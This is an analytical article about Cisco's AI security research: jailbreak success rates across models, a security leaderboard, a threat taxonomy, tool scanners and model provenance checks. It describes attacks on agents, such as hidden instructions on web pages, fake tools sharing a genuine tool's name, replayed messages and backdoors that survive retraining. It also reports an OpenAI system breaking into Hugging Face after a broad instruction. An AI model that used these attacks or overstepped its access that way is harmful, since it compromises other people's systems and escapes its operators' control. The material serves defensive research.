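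That helps explain why every model failed some of the time. But all 15 work in broadly this way, and their multi-turn rates still ranged from 8% to 88%, so the developers' choices must account for much of the difference. Chang and her co-authors had argued the same about the open-weight models.

One of Conley and Chang's recommendations is that companies review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. This rule covers eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the best multi-turn result. But it would miss a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests, so a buyer would also need a limit on the rates themselves.

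One objection to the tests is that they covered models without the filters and instructions that companies normally add to a finished product. Chang replies that such guardrails reduce the risk but don't remove it, and that "the base model sets the floor" for a product's security. That is plausible, although the study did not measure how much protection guardrails add. The authors concluded in SiliconANGLE (2026) that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". Cisco sells products for that purpose, so evidence on how well they work would be especially useful.

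### The LLM Security Leaderboard

Cisco launched its LLM Security Leaderboard, a public ranking of open and closed models, on 23 March 2026, before the closed-model study appeared. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explained the scoring in the launch announcement. Cisco subtracts each attack success rate from 100% to get a resistance rate, then averages the single-turn and multi-turn figures with equal weight. A score of 85 or more is "excellent", 70 to 84 "good", 50 to 69 "fair" and anything lower "poor". Cisco also breaks the results down by type of attack, using its own risk framework.

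Ortiz (2026) reported in *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs* that Anthropic had eight of the top ten places when the leaderboard launched. Claude Opus 4.5 came first, and two Mistral models came last. Shvartsman, in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*, gave scores from later that month, when Anthropic had seven of the top ten. Opus 4.5 still led with 93.3, the average of its scores for single-turn resistance (97.8) and multi-turn resistance (88.8). Cisco keeps adding models and updating the ranking, so the order may have changed since.

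The leaderboard's scores for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 match the rates in the May study. The two seem to share data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Equal weighting can also hide a serious weakness. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 on single-turn attacks and 75.3 on multi-turn attacks, and its average of 86.3 is rated "excellent" even though about one in four multi-turn attacks succeeded. The same formula gives Nova 2 Lite a 79, or "good", based on its results in the May study, although about a third of the single-prompt attacks succeeded. A company should therefore look at the score for the kind of attack it expects to face. Sambamoorthy and colleagues publish both scores for this reason and warn that a high rank does not guarantee safety.

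Cisco now has a commercial tie to Anthropic, the leaderboard's most successful developer. In November 2026, almost eight months after the first ranking, Cisco announced that AI Defense would use Anthropic's Claude Mythos to plan and carry out authorised attacks on customers' systems. There is no evidence that the relationship affected the scores.

An outside leaderboard gives some support to the ranking. FAR.AI launched it in July 2026 to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers four newer models. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Google's and xAI's models also had the highest multi-turn rates in Cisco's closed-model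 study.

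## Her classification of AI risks and her advice to companies

The attack types listed on Cisco's leaderboard come from the Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, which Cisco released on 16 December 2025 with Chang as lead author. It catalogues the ways people attack or misuse AI systems, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning. Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025) presented it as an answer to older guides that missed many threats specific to AI.

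### Security and safety in one framework

In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) define AI security as protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, disruption and tampering, and keeping them accountable. They added accountability to the usual aims of cybersecurity because agents act with permissions delegated by people, so somebody must be able to see and control what an agent does. They define AI safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently, in line with human values.

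Many older frameworks treat security and safety separately. Chang and her co-authors combined them because a single attack often involves both. An attacker may use a prompt injection, a security problem, to make a chatbot write hate speech, a safety problem. The same attack might also extract confidential training data. The authors therefore recommend trying different jailbreak methods against every kind of forbidden content.

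The framework covers less of safety than its own definition includes. Its objectives are attackers' goals, and its safety part lists harmful content. Neither has an obvious place for an agent that does damage while honestly trying to follow an instruction. A planned separate list of threats to agents may fill part of the gap.

The catalogue has four levels. An objective is what the attacker wants, a technique is a method of getting it, and a subtechnique is a variant of that method. Procedures, the lowest level, are the exact steps and tools, which change too quickly for the authors to list. The first release had 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The subtechniques include 25 categories of harmful content, from malware to unauthorised medical advice, which the appendix lists under a single objective.

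### From an attacker's goal to a test

One of the 19 objectives is "Communication Compromise", or OB-004. The attacker wants to intercept, alter or fake messages between an AI system and its users, or between parts of the system. The framework lists three techniques:

- agent injection, which introduces a rogue agent among agents that work together
- context boundary attacks, which exploit the limits of what a model can keep in view or the separation between sessions
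- protocol manipulation, which abuses the rules by which agents and tools exchange messages

Protocol manipulation has six subtechniques, including replaying an old message and giving a malicious tool the same name as a genuine one.

A company would first decide how much this objective matters to it. Chang and colleagues suggest considering business priorities, risk tolerance, industry, legal duties and system design. A bank whose agent looks up accounts through a database tool, for example, could register a second tool with the same name in a test copy of the system and see which one the agent uses. If the agent queries the fake tool, the bank could make the agent verify a tool's identity before connecting, then repeat the test with replayed messages and the other variants.

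The same attack would also fit elsewhere in the catalogue. The paper's example of "trusted agent spoofing", which is listed under a different objective, is a fake database tool, and "tool shadowing" and squatting on tools' names have their own entries. The paper acknowledges that one technique can serve several goals. But two companies could record the same incident under different codes, which would make it harder to share information, one of the framework's intended uses. Some codes also change meaning within the paper. For example, OB-002 means data theft in the main text and jailbreaks in the appendix.

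### How it compares and who uses it

The paper includes a table in which Cisco rates its own framework against three established ones: ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI; NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning; and the top-ten lists of risks from OWASP, a software security foundation. Cisco's framework gets a "yes" in all seven rows, and each of the other three gets a "yes" in one.

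Several rows match the design principles the authors had set for their own framework, so it was almost certain to score best. A "yes" shows only that a framework covers a subject, not how well. Some of the supposed gaps are deliberate. OWASP keeps its lists short so that developers can use them. ATLAS relies on documented attacks, which makes it slower to include new threats but gives companies more reason to take each entry seriously.

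Cisco's launch post, *The New Baseline for AI Security*, calls the framework "one of the first holistic attempts" to classify AI risks. The paper calls it the most comprehensive to date, a claim that needs an outside comparison to support it. Cisco also helped develop the standards it rates below its own framework, according to its public page, *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*.

The first release left most of the matching of attacks to defences for later. Some of it is now part of AIUC-1, a standard for evaluating AI agents. Cisco, MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory are technical contributors to the standard. Chang, Anderson, Dattani and Kvist gave the example of direct prompt injection, for which AIUC-1 requires third-party testing, detection of hostile input and real-time filtering. They promised a document that would match the rest of the framework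 in the same way. A company can use the matching to see which defences are relevant, but not how much protection they provide.

Cisco also uses the framework in AI Defense, whose standard test reports refer to it alongside the OWASP, MITRE and NIST catalogues. In practice, it supplements these older frameworks. Cisco promises regular updates and published another post about the framework nine months after the launch, so the counts from the first release may be out of date.

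### Agents and their tools

The catalogue lists 112 subtechniques, and in her 2026 interviews Chang advised companies to start with the attacks that are easiest to carry out and repeat. In Techstrong TV's *AI Model Provenance and the Limits of Country of Origin*, she described attackers as "just as lazy as the people who develop the technology".

The same year, Chang spoke to TFiR about *The State of AI Security Report 2026* (2026), Cisco's annual review of threats, policy and research, which she co-wrote. She said prompt injections and jailbreaks were still a very large problem, and cited attackers who had recently used Meta's AI to take over accounts. Her other main theme was the AI supply chain, which she considered vulnerable at every stage from choosing a model to deploying an agent. She warned that her team had written the report in December 2025 and that much had changed in the six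 months since.

Her main advice on agents is to treat each one like an untrusted person inside the company. The company should define what the agent is supposed to do and what it is allowed to do, then flag or stop anything else. The limits depend on the user, because an action that is routine for one person may be disastrous for another. She wants controls that stop an unauthorised action before it takes effect, since a log only helps afterwards.

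An agent that browses the web may follow instructions in text hidden from human readers. Chang compares this to a stop sign printed on a shirt, which could make a self-driving car halt. Attackers can also exploit an agent's tools, which it often connects to through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in late 2024. Chang's team built a free scanner that compares a tool's code with its description. If a tool is supposed to send email but also copies each message to an attacker, the scanner reports the mismatch.

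A clean scan does not cover later changes, so a company would need to scan again after updates. The framework has an entry for one such change, the "rug pull", in which an attacker replaces a component that people already trust. Chang's team takes its examples for agents and MCP partly from real attacks and partly from its own research and red teaming.

Agents can also do harm without an attacker. Chang told Techstrong TV that a broad instruction such as "Solve this problem" can give a model too much freedom. Her example was an incident in which an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. This kind of failure is hard to classify in her framework, but her advice still applies, because limiting an agent's access helps regardless of why it misbehaves.

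She leaves it to each company's risk and compliance staff to decide whether to download a model or use one on its developer's servers. Downloading a model gives the company more control, but it then has to check what it downloaded. Using the developer's servers may expose the company's data to another company.

### Checking where a model came from

Chang wants companies to check a model before they build an agent on it. If they think they have deployed Meta's Llama, they should confirm that they have. They should also know the model's provenance, the record of its origins, including the models and data it was built from. If a shop's chatbot suddenly starts producing Python code, this record could help the shop find out whether the cause is unsuitable training data or missing guardrails.

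In April 2026 her team released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that checks whether models share an origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that a description of a model's design isn't enough to establish this, because models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks. When the design doesn't show whether models are related, the kit compares their weights (the numbers learned in training) in five ways and combines the results into a single score. One comparison uses the relationships between a model's internal representations of pieces of text, a pattern that survives further training.

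Cisco tested the kit on 55 pairs of related models and 56 unrelated pairs. The kit classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly, or 96%. This is a good result, but Cisco chose the pairs. The four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4, and someone trying to hide a model's origin might make such changes. The kit also needs a model's weights, so customers can't use it on closed models. Its first database held about 150 models, while Hugging Face hosts more than two million.

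### Country of origin as a guide to risk

In August 2026 Chang applied the same idea to Chinese AI in a post titled "The 'U.S. vs. China' AI Trap", according to SecurityWeek's *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*. She argued that companies and governments rely too heavily on a model's country of origin. She accepted that the country helps show who is accountable and whose laws apply. But developers often build on other people's models, and the label reflects only the last publisher's country.

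A rule based on the label can therefore let in an American model built on Chinese weights. It can also exclude a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own servers, even if the Chinese publisher cannot see the data or update the model.

The post was based on a joint study with VAIL, a company that identifies models by their behaviour. In *Models don’t have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied Nemotron, a family of models from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA states that it built some of them on Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and others on its own weights or on Llama. The researchers wanted to know whether they could still detect that a model was built on Qwen after NVIDIA had trained it further.

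Cisco compared the weights of 184 models, and VAIL compared the behaviour of 1,159. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue and the 100 most similar in VAIL's, then calculated what share of each group were Qwen models. If Qwen ancestry left no trace, this share should be about the same as Qwen's share of the whole catalogue.

| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour (VAIL) |
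|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

For models built on Qwen, the share was 1.74 times the catalogue figure with Cisco's method and 1.89 times with VAIL's. Both methods also put the three groups in the expected order. The researchers shuffled the results among the groups 100,000 times to test whether the order could be due to chance. The reported probabilities imply that no shuffle of Cisco's data produced as strong an ordering, and only one shuffle of VAIL's did. But several of the models are variants of one another, so the evidence is weaker than those probabilities suggest.

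The two groups also overlap heavily, which the averages do not show. By Cisco's method, the share ranged from 7% to 33% for models built on Qwen and for those built on NVIDIA's own weights, so a buyer could not tell from this measure alone which kind a particular model was.

The study shows that a model's ancestry can leave traces, but NVIDIA's documentation had already shown that an American model can have Chinese ancestry. The researchers also didn't test whether any Nemotron model had inherited a weakness from Qwen. They cite earlier experiments in which planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, survived further training. A model can therefore inherit a weakness, but the study doesn't show how often this happens.

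Chang went further on Techstrong TV, where she called country of origin "a poor proxy for risk". Her study shows only that it is a poor guide to a model's ancestry. Her team's tests of open-weight models partly support her broader claim, since the two that failed most often in conversation came from France and the United States. But those tests measured resistance to jailbreaks, and a model that resists jailbreaks well can still contain a backdoor.

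In the August post on Cisco's website, she advised companies to ask suppliers which models and datasets they had used and who would keep access after release. She wants developers to publish this information routinely in a "model bill of materials", similar to the lists of components that some software makers provide. If somebody later found a backdoor in one model, companies could use these records to find other models descended from it. If the records were incomplete, a fingerprint could show where to investigate. Cisco has a commercial interest too, because AI Defense includes supply chain scanning.

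### The case for restricting Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Their committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

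The chairmen worry about dependence on Chinese AI models. American carriers bought network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to follow the same course, helped by Chinese state funds and subsidised computing. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

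The chairmen also raise a security concern, because a developer's choices shape how a model behaves and they think Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. They warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in the models' behavior.

Although their conclusions differ, Chang and the chairmen both want companies to know which models they are running. The chairmen also point out that a renamed copy can keep the original's behaviour. Cursor is an example for both sides because its Composer 2 model was partly the work of a Chinese startup. Chang's study could support a wider ban, since anyone who distrusts Qwen has reason to distrust an American model built on it. Chang and colleagues take no position on which restrictions governments should adopt, but they accept that a government may use a model's country of origin directly as a criterion for sanctions, purchasing or industrial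 policy. This covers much of the chairmen's argument about dependence.

The disagreement is mainly about security. Chang's case is strong when the danger is remote access, because a company can check who hosts a model and who can update it. It is weaker for hidden backdoors, which a fingerprint would not reveal and ordinary tests might miss, so a buyer also has to consider who could have planted one and why. The developer's government matters here, especially if, as Chang argued in 2014, China's cyber activity serves the party's interests. Excluding Chinese models from sensitive government work may be reasonable, but the rule would also need to cover their known descendants.

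### Claude Mythos and authorised attacks

Chang's post of 9 November 2026 with Varakantam is a product announcement about adding Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to AI Defense. *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* (Narcisi, 2026) reported that Cisco revealed the addition the same day at its conference in Melbourne.

AI Defense already offered a standard test and an adaptive one. The standard test tries thousands of common attacks in minutes. For the adaptive test, a customer describes its concerns in plain language, and the software analyzes the target, designs attacks to match and changes them based on the target's responses. Mythos strengthens the adaptive test by suggesting attacks and helping turn them into working ones.

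Attackers may already have similar help, or may get it soon. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported in September that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an earlier model considered too dangerous for general release. This strengthens the case for giving defenders access to Mythos, but a tool that finds ways into a customer's systems could also find ways into other people's.

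Chang and Varakantam name three controls to prevent such misuse. Authorisation restricts testing to targets the customer has permission to test, attribution links the work to a named operator, and audit records it. Customers choose the target and the aim but do not get open access to Mythos. These limits follow Chang's general advice to give an agent a clear job and restrict what it can reach.

Authorisation is the most important of the three because attribution and audit mostly help after something has gone wrong, although they may discourage misuse. Authorisation will only work if Cisco checks that customers have permission to test their chosen targets. The software must also stop when an attack on an approved system gives access to someone else's system.
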